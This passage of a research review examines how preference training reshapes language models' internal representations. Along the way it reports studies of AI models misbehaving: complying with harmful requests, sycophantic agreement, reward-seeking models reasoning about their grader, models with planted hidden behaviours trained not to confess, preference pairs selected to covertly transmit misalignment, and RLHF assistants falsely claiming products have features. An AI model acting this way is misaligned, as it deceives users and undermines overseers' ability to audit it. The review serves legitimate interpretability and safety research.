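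The researchers collected 150 prompts with this pattern. For each one, they ran both versions' answers through the SFT network, averaged the activations over each answer, and subtracted the SFT answer's average from the DPO answer's. They used the mean of these differences as a vector for the behaviour. They then calculated a similar difference between the chosen and rejected answers of each training pair and ranked all 378,000 pairs by cosine similarity with the behaviour vector. In the top-ranked pairs, the prompt requested offensive or explicit material, often with detailed instructions on style, and the chosen answer complied while the rejected one refused. GPT-4o had scored the answers that went into these pairs, and the highest-scoring one became the chosen answer.

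They then retrained the network without the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, and harmful responses on 120 prompts from real chatbot users fell by 63%. Swapping the labels of those pairs instead of removing them cut harmful responses by 78% but made the network slightly worse at maths. Rankings by an AI judge and by a gradient-based method also helped, but less at this scale, and did better when the researchers removed only a few pairs. Ranking the pairs cost about $30 with the behaviour vector, $320 with gradients and $500 with the AI judge.

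Twenty language models had written the data, and dropping every pair that contained an answer from any of four of them gave the largest reduction, 84%. This result is weaker evidence about the cause, because the filter also removed many unrelated pairs and different rankings gave different sets of four models.

Retraining is much stronger evidence than a correlation between data and behaviour, since it shows that the removed pairs contributed to the flaw. But more than a third of the harmful responses remained after filtering. The training data also contained similar requests where the chosen answer refused, so the labels were contradictory and the network generalised from the wrong ones.

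### Lessons that individual pairs don't show

Filtering worked much less well for the four narrow behaviours. The retraining results don't fully support the claim in Goodfire's announcement that its method "hands you the specific clusters of examples responsible". Removing the cluster that seemed to teach benchmark recognition left the rate at 28%, slightly higher than with ordinary DPO. To stop the invented links, the researchers removed 9,732 pairs with web addresses in the chosen answer, 3.75% of the data. This undid only about 15% of the increase, though it was the only statistically reliable reduction among the four behaviours.

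The remaining pairs must therefore have taught the network to produce links, even though the filter had removed the pairs that visibly did so. Perhaps they taught it to write detailed, authoritative answers, and it learned to include links as part of that style. For the fan fiction, Bhalla and colleagues found a much larger cluster of similar stories in the SFT data. DPO on pairs about something else may have strengthened a habit the network already had. Ai2 (2026), the institute that created Dolci, is cautious even about the safety result, saying that it traces part of the regression to particular pairs.

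*How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) gives a clearer example of learning from unrelated data. It searched 260,000 Olmo 3 preference pairs for requests for advice in 26 product categories. The brand that the network came to favour was named first in three chosen answers and one rejected answer, yet DPO shifted the network's brand choices. DPO also changed preferences unrelated to brands. When asked to choose a sauce, the 7-billion-parameter model picked pesto 27% of the time after SFT and 67% after DPO. In Tülu 3, where GPT-4o was the judge, DPO moved the network's choices towards GPT-4o's favourite brands by about 8 percentage points. The network may therefore pick up a judge's tastes from labels on other subjects.

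Researchers can also produce this effect on purpose. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used a small OLMo 2 model to score 740,000 preference pairs and select 25,000 that should transmit sycophancy or misalignment. Earlier work on this selection method reports that such pairs look unrelated to the trait, but DPO on them strengthened the trait more than DPO on randomly selected pairs, and the effect carried over to other models. The study's method could recover descriptions of the hidden traits from the selected pairs, so the pairs contain information about the traits even if a reader can't see it.

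### Why a predicted feature is not a mechanism

These methods use internal representations mainly to describe text. In the OLMo 2 study, the SFT network processed both versions' answers, so the behaviour vector shows how the SFT network represents the DPO network's writing. Bhalla and colleagues also compared features of the two networks' answers. Even if these methods correctly predict that answers will become more polite, they don't show whether DPO activated an old neuron, loosened a gate, reconnected existing parts or built a new circuit.

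Bhalla and colleagues also tested refusals more directly. They calculated a refusal vector from the SFT network and added it to the activations of each trained network at varying strengths. The vector controlled refusals about as well in the DPO network as in the SFT network, even though DPO had made the network comply with more harmful requests. This fits the idea that training makes an existing refusal mechanism trigger less often, although the test doesn't show what changed the trigger.

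## Does the trained network represent its reward?

The methods in the previous section predict how a network's answers will change, but they don't show whether the network contains anything like the reward. The claim that a network "represents its reward" can mean three things, each of which needs different evidence.

Suppose labellers reward politeness, and training raises a network's share of polite answers from 20% to 65%. Its behaviour now fits the reward, but it may have become more likely to use courteous words without estimating the labellers' scores. A probe may also be able to predict those scores from the network's activations, but it might do so equally well for any network that can tell polite text from rude text. A stronger claim than either is that the network uses an estimate of the reward to choose its answer.

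To test the strongest claim, researchers would have to change the network's estimate of reward and check that the network switches to whichever answer now has the higher estimate. But changing a direction that only encodes politeness could also make the network switch answers. Researchers would therefore also have to test cases where the more polite answer earns less reward, such as a topic on which labellers prefer bluntness, and show that the estimate is higher for the answer that earns more.

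### The implicit reward

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in a paper subtitled *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. The subtitle refers to the implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Calculating it requires running both the trained network ($\pi$) and the network from before DPO training ($\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$), then comparing their probabilities for every token of the answer. The trained network doesn't need the earlier network's probabilities to generate text, so the formula doesn't require it to compute this reward.

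The formula also gives a reward for training that never took place. As Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, point out, under mild conditions one can treat any language model as the result of fine-tuning any other, with the reward

$$r_{1\to 2}(x,y) = c(x) + \beta \log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)},$$

where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. They applied this to Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, asking for the greatest thing ever in one word. Because the raw ratio gives extreme scores to words that neither model would use, they weighted it by the average of the two models' probabilities. "Freedom" then had the highest reward of more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest. Nobody made Llama by fine-tuning Gemma, so this reward describes how the two models differ and nothing that either of them learned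 from feedback.

A base model also has an implicit reward. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a proof that one can derive a reward from the next-token scores of any ordinarily trained language model, if its training text counts as near-optimal behaviour. So the existence of such a reward isn't evidence that preference training added one.

A network can have an accurate implicit reward and still give bad answers. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on pairs of routes through a graph. The chosen route was a Hamiltonian cycle, which visits every point once and returns to the start along existing connections, and the rejected one was not. On new graphs, the implicit reward was higher for the correct route 99.3% of the time, but the network couldn't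 write a single correct route itself.

This is possible because, under the tilt formula, a higher reward multiplies an answer's odds only by a limited factor, so a correct route that was extremely rare before training can stay rare. The network also may not represent whether the whole route is correct. Both routes list every point once, so the wrong one must include a step between unconnected points. The network could give each such step a slightly lower probability, and an overall score for the route would exist only once someone added up the log-probabilities.

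Implicit rewards also depend heavily on wording. Razin and colleagues trained implicit and ordinary reward models from the same six language models on UltraFeedback's AI-generated labels. The implicit models usually ranked paraphrased or translated answers less accurately than the ordinary ones, but did as well or better on maths and code. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) had found implicit rewards consistently less accurate than ordinary ones in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. According to Razin and colleagues, an update that raises one answer's implicit reward can fail to change, or even lower, the reward of another answer with the same meaning. If a general estimate of quality controlled the network's probabilities, rewording an answer should affect its implicit reward less.

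### Learned feedback patterns

In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2023), Marks, Abdullah and colleagues made an early attempt to find the reward in a trained network's activations. They define a "learned feedback pattern" as any change in activations that training causes and that improves the network's score on the task. They looked for these patterns in small models, most with 70 to 160 million parameters.

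In one task, researchers used PPO to train three models to continue film reviews positively. The reward came from VADER, a dictionary in which ten people rated each word from −4 to +4, so the human judgements concerned single words rather than whole answers. For each model, the researchers picked the five MLP layers whose weights had changed most, trained sparse autoencoders on those layers' activations, and fed the autoencoders' output to a probe.

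The probe's training targets came from sets of three sentences, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". The feedback value for "great" was the distance between its activations and those for "okay", and the value for "awful" was its distance from "okay" with a minus sign. A linear regression then learned to predict these values from a single word's activations.

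The predictions barely matched the real ratings. Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings and is zero for unrelated ones, was 0.042, 0.023 and 0.093 for the three models. Only the last figure, for Pythia-160m, was statistically significant, and it means the probe ordered a pair of words correctly about 55% of the time. The probe for GPT-Neo predicted −0.81 for "precious", which people had rated +2.7.

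The probes did better at telling good words from bad ones, getting the sign right for 76% to 82% of positive words and 84% to 92% of negative words. This is hard to reconcile with the tau result if both cover the same words, because signs this accurate would put most pairs of one positive and one negative word in the right order. With equal numbers of each, tau should be above 0.3. The sign is also weak evidence about what the network learned, because the researchers supplied it when they added the minus sign.

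For the other two tasks, the researchers trained models with DPO, one set on Anthropic's human-labelled comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness and another on pairs in which the chosen answer was the more toxic one. The probes classified texts as positive or negative with at least 99.8% accuracy. These texts were rewrites of existing conversations, not the answers people had compared. A Llama model had graded the conversations for toxicity, danger and bias, and the researchers used the grades to produce positive, neutral and negative versions.

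The probes were nearly perfectly accurate whether training had rewarded toxicity or discouraged it. For the toxic models, the researchers swapped the positive and negative labels. The probes were therefore probably detecting toxicity, which a network can represent regardless of its reward. Probing the same models before training could have settled this, but Marks and colleagues report only one baseline, a regression with random weights, and only for the film reviews.

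Marks and colleagues also checked which features the film-review probes relied on. GPT-4 described the features that appeared in two autoencoders of different sizes and judged whether each was relevant to the task. Those it judged relevant were active two to five times as often as the average feature on words that the probe rated very positive. Setting them to zero lowered the average reward from 1.95 to 1.69 in Pythia-160m and from 2.07 to 1.96 in Pythia-70m, and had no effect in GPT-Neo. Zeroing the features is a causal test, but a network that writes positive reviews needs features for positive words whether or not it estimates a reward. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't explain how the features produce the behaviour.

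### Reading what people actually chose

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) used the real human choices in Anthropic's data and got much weaker results. The model was Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, which passes each token through the same layers four times. On 8,000 new pairs of replies, a linear probe identified the one a person had preferred 61.5% of the time, and a small nonlinear network 64.9%. Always choosing the longer reply gave 51.8%. The reward models for InstructGPT predicted their own labellers' choices 72.4% of the time, so noisy labels probably account for part of the shortfall from 100%.

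An earlier version of the paper reported 95.2% accuracy for a more elaborate classifier. In that test, the preferred reply always came first, and the classifier tended to choose the first reply. When Kirin swapped the order, accuracy fell to 19.2%. Averaging each pair's score over both orders gave 64.7% accuracy.

Little of this information seems to come from later training. With a less accurate probing procedure, accuracy was 55.5% on the base model, 56.5% on the Thinking version and 57.0% on a version with additional reinforcement learning. Sinha and colleagues likewise found that probes on chat models could predict AI-made preference labels even before the models were trained with any of the six algorithms. So the preferences that probes detect may just reflect the network's ordinary understanding of text.

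### Inside reward models

A reward model has to represent the reward because it outputs a score. It computes this score from its final hidden state using a fixed vector and a bias, $r = w_r\cdot h_{\mathrm{final}} + b$. But the reward model is a separate network, and in RLHF only its scores reach the network under training, so that network need not develop the same internal representations.

The fixed vector $w_r$ makes reward models convenient to study. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) applied it to the residual stream at every layer to track the score gap between the preferred answer and the other one. In Skywork-Reward, an 8-billion-parameter model, the gap reached half its final size only after about 90% of the layers. In ArmoRM, which combines 19 objectives, it reached that point on average after 64% to 78% of the layers. In both models, the last MLP layer was among the ten largest direct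 contributors to the gap in at least 192 of 200 pairs for each quality tested.

Swapping activations between the preferred and the rejected answer pointed to different components. For one pair about helpfulness, the last three MLP layers had almost no effect on Skywork's score, while the first changed it by 30.3. Nadaf concludes that the components that appear to carry the reward aren't the ones it depends on. But the scores of two answers about helpfulness differed by only 6.4 on average, so a change of 30.3 suggests that the swap disrupted the model. The comparison also used only one pair for each of three qualities.

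Other researchers have looked for recognisable features in reward models. An online post, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on a 7-billion-parameter reward model to find what raised and lowered its scores. *SAFER* (2025) selected features whose activations differed most between chosen and rejected answers and kept those that GPT-4o rated highly relevant to safety. It then used them to decide which preference data to corrupt or clean up. These features help explain the scores, but they don't show what a language model trained on those scores will represent.

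Reward models also encode values that don't come from the preference labels. Christian and colleagues used ten leading reward models to score every possible one-word answer to 54 versions of questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" and "What is the worst thing ever?" Models built on Llama gave relatively high rankings to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while those built on Gemma did so for words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The same difference appeared in the word probabilities of the pretrained Llama and Gemma models.

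To rule out differences in the feedback, the researchers trained their own reward models from chat versions of Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. The gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed over roughly the first third of training, then stopped closing. In further runs with different amounts of data, it took about 100,000 preference pairs to bring the two close together. Two existing reward models still differed markedly after more than 630,000 pairs, though their training included a rule that preserves the language model's original abilities. If a language model trained with one of these reward models came to favor freedom over love, that preference could have come from its own pretraining, the reward model's pretraining or the labels.

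### Rewards that a program can check

Some of the strongest claims about reward inside language models concern rewards for correct answers to maths problems. A program can check the answers without human judgement, so the reward is much less ambiguous than a preference label.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for a network's estimate of the value $V(s)$ of a partly written answer $s$, which is the probability that the network will reach a correct result if it continues from there. They trained a small probe to predict this value from the hidden state and found that its accuracy stayed about the same when they removed more than 99% of its inputs. They call the remaining inputs value neurons, although these are positions in the residual stream and not the MLP neurons described earlier.

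They also trained a probe to detect changes in the value, given by

$$\delta_t = \gamma V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1}),$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor. With $\gamma = 1$, a paragraph that raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.8 has a $\delta$ of 0.5. By analogy with the brain's response to unexpected rewards, they call the numbers that predict this change dopamine neurons. When the probe chose among four possible next paragraphs at each step, three models solved 72.3% of problems on average, compared with 66.1% for random choices. The signal is therefore useful, but an outside program was using it, which doesn't show that the network does so itself.

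The value estimate is a weaker finding than its name suggests. The researchers mostly measured it before the network started answering, so it reflects how hard the question is, not which answer would score better. Across four models, it ranked a question the model would answer correctly above one it wouldn't 67% of the time. Ranking by question length alone was correct 62% of the time, and was more accurate than the value neurons in one of the models.

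Xu and colleagues also tried to show that the network depends on these neurons. Setting the top 1% to zero in a single layer cut a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on maths problems from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%, while zeroing random ones had almost no effect. Factual recall hardly changed. But if the network used these neurons to estimate its chance of success, giving them a false value should make it too confident or too cautious, and the researchers didn't test this. The drop in accuracy could also mean that the same positions hold something else the network needs for maths. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and say the neurons they identified may overlap with positions that have unusually large activations.

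A reward signal read from activations can also reflect simpler properties of the text. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, trained a sparse autoencoder on Llama's activations for 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward pieces of reasoning from reinforcement learning. A few selected features separated the two groups cleanly. But 99% of the high-reward texts contained a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward texts. A classifier that used only the text's length, whether it had a boxed answer and whether its reasoning section was closed ranked a high-reward text above a low-reward one 70% of the time. A classifier that used the words of the text did so at least 75% of the time. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that most of the separation reflects whether the solution was complete, not how good the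 reasoning was.

### Does the network act on an evaluation?

The clearest attempt to test whether a network uses an evaluation looks at the network's own preferences between tasks. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) offered Gemma 3 27B and a larger Qwen model pairs of tasks and recorded which task each model chose. It used these choices to compute a utility score for each task, much as the Bradley-Terry model turns comparisons into rewards. It then trained a linear probe to predict the scores from the activations at the end of the task description.

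The paper sets three requirements for an evaluative representation: it should predict choices in new contexts, change when the model's evaluation changes, and alter choices when researchers steer along it. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an online post, reports results for a probe of this kind. The probe's predictions correlated at 0.82 with measured preferences on new topics. An instruction such as "You hate cheese" shifted the choices and the probe's scores together. Steering changed the probability of choosing a task by about 17% on borderline cases, which the post describes as a weak causal effect.

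This result comes much closer than those from the other probes to showing that a network uses an evaluation. But the probe predicts which tasks the network chooses, while labellers judge which answer is better. To connect the two, researchers would need to train copies of the same network on opposite preference labels and see whether the probe's direction follows the labels. They would also need to check whether that direction already exists in the base model.

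Some networks seem to consider how their answers will be scored. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines a reward-seeker as a model that aims at its grader's judgements instead of the behaviour its developers intended. It cites reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models reasoned explicitly about what the grader wanted, without special prompting. The grader is an automated process, so these reports don't show that models represent human raters similarly. A further test would also be needed to show that written reasoning about a grader determines the answer.

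For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic trained a model on documents about supposed biases of reward models, then trained it to exploit some of them. If the model also acts on a bias that appears only in the documents, it can't have learned to do so by being rewarded for it. Such behavior can provide strong evidence that the model uses what it knows about its reward.

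However, even a clear success would show only that a network can learn to pursue a reward that has been described to it. The documents describe what the reward model supposedly scores highly, and ordinary preference data never include such a description. A network could infer its raters' tastes from thousands of labels, but it could also learn only the properties that the chosen answers tend to share. Training on documents may also make the result unusually easy to find, as the studies of narrowly trained models suggested.

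*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. Some versions learned the behaviour from documents that described it and others from example conversations. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, some more strongly than others. An AI agent that could only chat with a model identified its behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. Access to sparse autoencoder features brought little improvement for any type of model. The best tool generated varied openings for the model to continue as plain text, which raised the rate to 58.0%. This tool worked much better on the models trained on documents, and the rate reached 86.6% for those trained less strongly not to confess.

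## What happens to representations of facts, truth, refusal and politics?

A probe for a learned reward may instead be detecting a property that the network could recognise before any feedback. Researchers can study such a property by finding it in the base model and checking whether it is still there, in the same form, after training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for factual knowledge, truth, refusal and confidence, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

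They compared each base model with the developer's finished Instruct model and with an SFT model that had no preference training. The Instruct models weren't built on these SFT models. For Llama, the SFT model was the Tülu 3 checkpoint, while Meta made the Instruct model with its own SFT and DPO. The SFT results therefore show what SFT alone can do, but the difference between the SFT and Instruct models doesn't measure the effect of preference training.

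### Where the network retrieves facts

Du and colleagues wrote pairs of statements that differ only in their subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They gave the network four worked examples, then had it label a statement TRUE or FALSE. To map where the relevant fact affects the answer, they patched activations from the true statement into the false one, one layer and one token at a time, and measured the log-odds of "TRUE".

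Training barely changed these maps. Across seven sets of statements, the maps of the Llama base and Instruct models had a correlation of 0.98 or higher, and the correlation between the base and SFT models was almost the same. The maps were stable even for a set of facts taken from the SFT training data.

These correlations probably overstate the similarity. Before comparing the maps, the researchers set every value in the lower half of the range to zero, so the many unimportant positions agree automatically. Each map also averages over many statements. It shows where the network picks up facts of a certain kind, but an individual fact could change without affecting the map.

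The researchers then patched activations between the networks. Patches from the base model into the tuned model almost always worked, but patches in the other direction often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that the tuned networks still use the old representations of facts and have also developed new ones. The asymmetry supports this, because patches should have failed in both directions if tuning had only changed the coordinates of the representations.

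### The direction for truth

To find a direction for truth, the researchers subtracted the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones. The directions in the base, SFT and Instruct models were very similar. In the frozen-probe test described earlier, a probe fitted on the Llama base model and applied unchanged to the Instruct model was about as accurate as the Instruct model's own probe, with differences between −2.3 and +3.8 percentage points across six topics. The differences were even smaller for the SFT model. These results suggest that the encoding itself stayed in place.

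The base model's direction could also steer the Instruct model. When the researchers used it to push the Instruct model towards "false", the model labelled "The city of Paris is in France" FALSE with a probability close to 1. Steering with the Instruct model's own direction was no more effective.

In these tests, the network judges statements that someone else wrote, so they don't show that the same direction determines whether the network's own answers are true. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing that in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along various truth directions and measured the log-odds of the correct answer to a factual question against a wrong one. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the log-odds by only 0.05 on average, and a direction common to all kinds lowered them by 0.07. The truth direction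 may be more useful for detecting what a network represents as true than for controlling what it asserts.

### Refusal and confidence

Chat models represent refusal largely along one direction in their activations. Du and colleagues estimated this direction from the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. The base model's direction had little similarity to those of the SFT and Instruct models. The Llama Instruct model refused 8% of harmless requests when they added the base model's direction to its activations, and all of them when they added its own.

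The direction from the SFT model made the Instruct model refuse 98% of harmless requests, although neither model was trained from the other. SFT alone can therefore produce a refusal direction that works in a model with preference training. This fits the earlier finding that a refusal vector from just before DPO worked about equally well afterwards. Most of the change seems to happen before preference training, or at least doesn't require it.

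Training may have created a strong link from harmfulness to refusal instead of rotating an existing refusal direction. The Llama base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, so the difference between its representations of harmful and harmless requests probably reflects harmfulness more than refusal. In the tuned models, the harmful requests and the refused requests are nearly the same, so that difference reflects both harmfulness and refusal.

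Finished chat models tend to be overconfident compared with their base models, but Du and colleagues had less success finding the cause. They looked at entropy neurons, which sit in the last MLP layer and have large output weights but hardly affect which word scores highest. These neurons act through the final rescaling step, much like a temperature setting, and make the network more or less sure of its choice. Du and colleagues picked ten such neurons in each network, and eight to ten of them were the same before and after training, with nearly the same weights.

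Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence, and they leave its cause open. But they compared only the neurons' weights. In the toxicity experiments, neurons with unchanged weights still contributed differently because their inputs had shifted. The same could be true of the entropy neurons, and measuring their activations would settle the question.

### Political leaning

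Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, asked whether a chat model gives balanced political answers because it has lost its representation of partisanship. Tam had earlier fitted a linear probe to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's activations on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. At layer 18, the probe ranked a Republican's tweet above a Democrat's 93.5% of the time. Tam then measured where 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be...", fell along the probe's direction in the base and Instruct models.

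The base model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25, and the Instruct model's only from −0.01 to 0.39. The base model continued "The Heritage Foundation promotes..." in the foundation's own voice, while the Instruct model called it a conservative think tank and listed its positions.

The narrower range is hard to interpret. Tam fitted the probe only on the Instruct model and acknowledges that the base model's scores may not measure partisanship. The 84 prompts also activated fewer SAE features in the Instruct model than in the base model (244 compared with 706), so the Instruct model's activations may have become more alike in general. Measuring the spread along random directions would show whether the narrowing is specific to politics.

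A score's position can also mislead. Almost all the Instruct model's scores were on the Republican side of zero, although its text was balanced. The feature that contributed most to this represented formal writing with numbered points and cited statistics. That style was more common among Republicans in the tweets, so the probe for party also detected format.

Tam's steering experiment is more informative. Tam identified five features for political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden or progressive advocacy, by reading the tweets that activated each feature most. These features were active on a few of the 84 prompts in the base model and on none in the Instruct model. Tam then added two of them to the activations of both models. Adding the anti-Biden feature made the base model call federal diversity programs "a joke", while the Instruct model kept describing what the programs are designed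 to do.

Tam concludes that training left the partisan structure intact but stopped it from influencing the text. One argument for this, that steering moved the partisan score by exactly the same amount in both models, is weak because adding a fixed vector changes the score by a fixed amount in any network.

"Cut" is also too strong a word, because the evidence better fits a weakened connection. In Tam's earlier work, pushing the same Instruct model along the whole partisan direction reversed its stance on some issues. The whole direction moved the score by up to 12, while the political features moved it by at most 1.5.

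The study also cannot show which training stage weakened it, because Tam compared only the start and the end. Meta trained the Instruct model with several rounds of SFT, rejection sampling (keeping only the best of several answers) and DPO. SFT on balanced example answers could have produced the same result without any preference labels.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy has a closer historical link to preference labels. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported that both people and reward models sometimes preferred answers that agreed with the user over correct ones. Since then, people have usually explained sycophancy by saying that training on such preferences teaches networks to seek approval. Labels can also teach narrower forms of sycophancy, such as the praise for nonsensical physics that DPO on Dolci encouraged.

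Models without preference training can also agree with a user's wrong opinion. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models multiple-choice questions together with a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models chose the user's answer 64% of the time on average, and each did so at least 46% of the time. The seven included OPT, Pythia and Falcon, which had no preference training. Some of this agreement may be copying by models that couldn't answer the question themselves.

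Whether a network still represents the correct answer while giving the agreeable one matters for the theory of approval-seeking. Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to look for the correct answer in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It pulled ahead at around layers 16 to 19 when the prompt contained no opinion, but didn't gain a clear lead at any layer when the prompt contained a wrong one. Despite the paper's title, the network doesn't seem to arrive at the correct answer first and then override it.

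But the logit lens only detects information already in output form. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, used patching to look for earlier signals in the same model. They selected science questions that the model answered correctly when no opinion was given but incorrectly after the user stated a wrong answer. They ran each question with and without the opinion, then copied the last token's activations from the run without the opinion into the run with it.

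A control experiment swapped the letters of two options, which changes the correct letter without adding an opinion. Patching began to undo the effect of the opinion at about layer 12, but it could undo the effect of the swap only from layer 17, where the network retrieves its answer. The opinion therefore reaches the last token before the network has chosen an answer, and then influences the choice.

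A small group of attention heads carries the user's opinion. Replacing the outputs of four of them with their outputs from the run without the opinion cut the rate of sycophantic answers on these questions from 100% to 13.5%. The heads appear to carry a pointer to the user's preferred option, because their output had little effect when the researchers moved it to an unrelated question. The later heads that retrieve the answer held the correct answer in the run without the opinion, but held the user's answer when the opinion was present. This is again little sign that the model holds on to the correct answer internally while giving the user's.

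The result differs when the user only asks "Are you sure?" without suggesting another answer. Several other heads then strongly encode the correct answer while the model switches away from it, and Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress it. But the model had given that answer one turn earlier, so the heads may encode its previous answer rather than the correct one. Repeating the test on questions that the model first got wrong would distinguish between these explanations.

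Two other studies find information about sycophancy in the activations, though its meaning is similarly uncertain. According to Chen and colleagues, Pandey's *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) identified attention heads common to sycophancy and lying. Pandey found these heads by contrasting correct with incorrect user opinions, so the heads respond to whether an opinion is true. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) predicted from a reasoning model's activations how strongly it favoured the correct answer over the user's, and explained up to 74% of the variation. In one Llama-based model, probes on the activations detected sycophancy much better than classifiers given only the text, but in a Falcon model the text-only classifiers did better.

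### What training changed about sycophancy

Chen and colleagues also compared the Llama base and Instruct models head by head. They measured the effect of a patch as

$$\frac{d_{\text{patched}}-d_{\text{opinion}}}{d_{\text{plain}}-d_{\text{opinion}}},$$

where $d$ is the score of the original answer minus the score of the user's answer. If $d$ is 4 in the plain run and −2 after the opinion, a patch that raises it to 1 has an effect of 0.5, because it closes half the gap.

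Most of the important heads were the same in both models. The ten strongest retrieval heads had an average effect of 0.117 in the base model and 0.118 in the Instruct model. For the ten strongest opinion heads, the average rose from 0.051 to 0.116. The researchers chose the opinion heads because they were strong in the Instruct model, which by itself makes an increase likely. But they chose the retrieval heads in a similar way, and their average effect barely changed.

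Of the four outcomes in the first section, this result is closest to the one in which existing machinery becomes more active. One flaw in the comparison is that the base model has no concept of a user, so its prompt included a bare statement of the wrong answer. The base model's heads may respond to any assertion, and training may have taught the network to treat users' opinions as especially important.

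Ying and colleagues also found that the representation changed. They fitted probes on ordinary true and false statements and tested whether these could tell sycophantic answers from honest ones. In the base versions of an 8-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the probes ranked a pair of answers correctly 74% of the time. In the chat versions, this fell to 59% and 62%, close to chance. However, a probe fitted directly on sycophantic answers distinguished them almost perfectly in the larger chat model.

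The chat model's representations thus separate sycophantic from honest answers, but along a direction less related to other falsehoods. This qualifies the finding that training preserves the truth direction, which holds for simple statements. The probe could also be detecting deference to the user, so the result doesn't prove that the network represents its sycophantic answer as false.

All these comparisons cover every stage after pretraining. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) comes closer to isolating DPO. It compares a sycophancy vector computed from the difference between the DPO and SFT checkpoints with vectors computed from the SFT checkpoint alone. One of the SFT-only vectors was the most effective at making a model give in to the user, so a usable direction for sycophancy existed before DPO. That vector came from answers with added phrases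 such as "You're right, I apologize for the mistake", which may explain why it worked best.

### Approval or persuasion?

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, doubt that approval is the main cause of sycophancy. They argue that a network treats the user's claim as evidence and gives it too much weight, as it might any other claim in the prompt. In their tests, four commercial models adopted wrong answers from experts, reference works and lookup tools even more readily than from users. The user's opinion had about the same effect whether the models were told that the user or only a private grader would see the answer.

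They also searched for the weights behind sycophancy in two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Setting 1,000 weights to zero, about one in ten million, reduced sycophancy on new questions and left general abilities nearly intact. It also made the models less willing to accept correct information from reliable sources. When they repeated the search using only claims from such sources, about a third of the selected weights matched those from the sycophancy search. Two sycophancy searches with different random seeds shared 70% to 85% of their weights, so the weights behind the two behaviours overlap but aren't identical.

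This explanation fits the heads already present in the base model, but preference training could still have increased the weight given to users' claims in particular. The commercial models did follow an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

### Belief and assertion

The largest gap between what a model can report and what it asserts comes from a study of RLHF, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers borrow the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech that is indifferent to the truth. They tested two Llama models as shopping assistants before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The main text doesn't specify whether people or a language model supplied the ratings.

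In each scenario, a customer wanted a product with a certain feature. The assistant had information that indicated the cheapest product had the feature, indicated that it lacked the feature, or did not settle whether it had the feature. Another language model then judged what the assistant had claimed. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had the feature, and the last column expresses the change in log-odds.

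| The assistant's information | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | +1.8 |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% | +3.0 |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | +2.8 |

To measure the model's "belief", the researchers asked it a separate multiple-choice question and recorded the probability $p$ that it gave to the feature being present. With $y$ equal to 1 for a positive claim and 0 for a negative one, their Bullshit Index is

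$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r(p,y)|,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between belief and claim. The index is 0 when claims follow beliefs perfectly and 1 when they are unrelated. It rose by 0.285 after RLHF. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had not become confused about the facts but had become less committed to reporting them.

Measured in log-odds, RLHF made positive claims more likely by roughly similar amounts in all three cases. The gap between products with and without the feature shrank only from 4.0 to 3.0, so the claims still depended considerably on the facts. A general push towards "yes" is enough to raise the index, because claims that hardly vary can't correlate strongly with anything. Much of the change could therefore be close to the constant shift that some researchers attribute to DPO.

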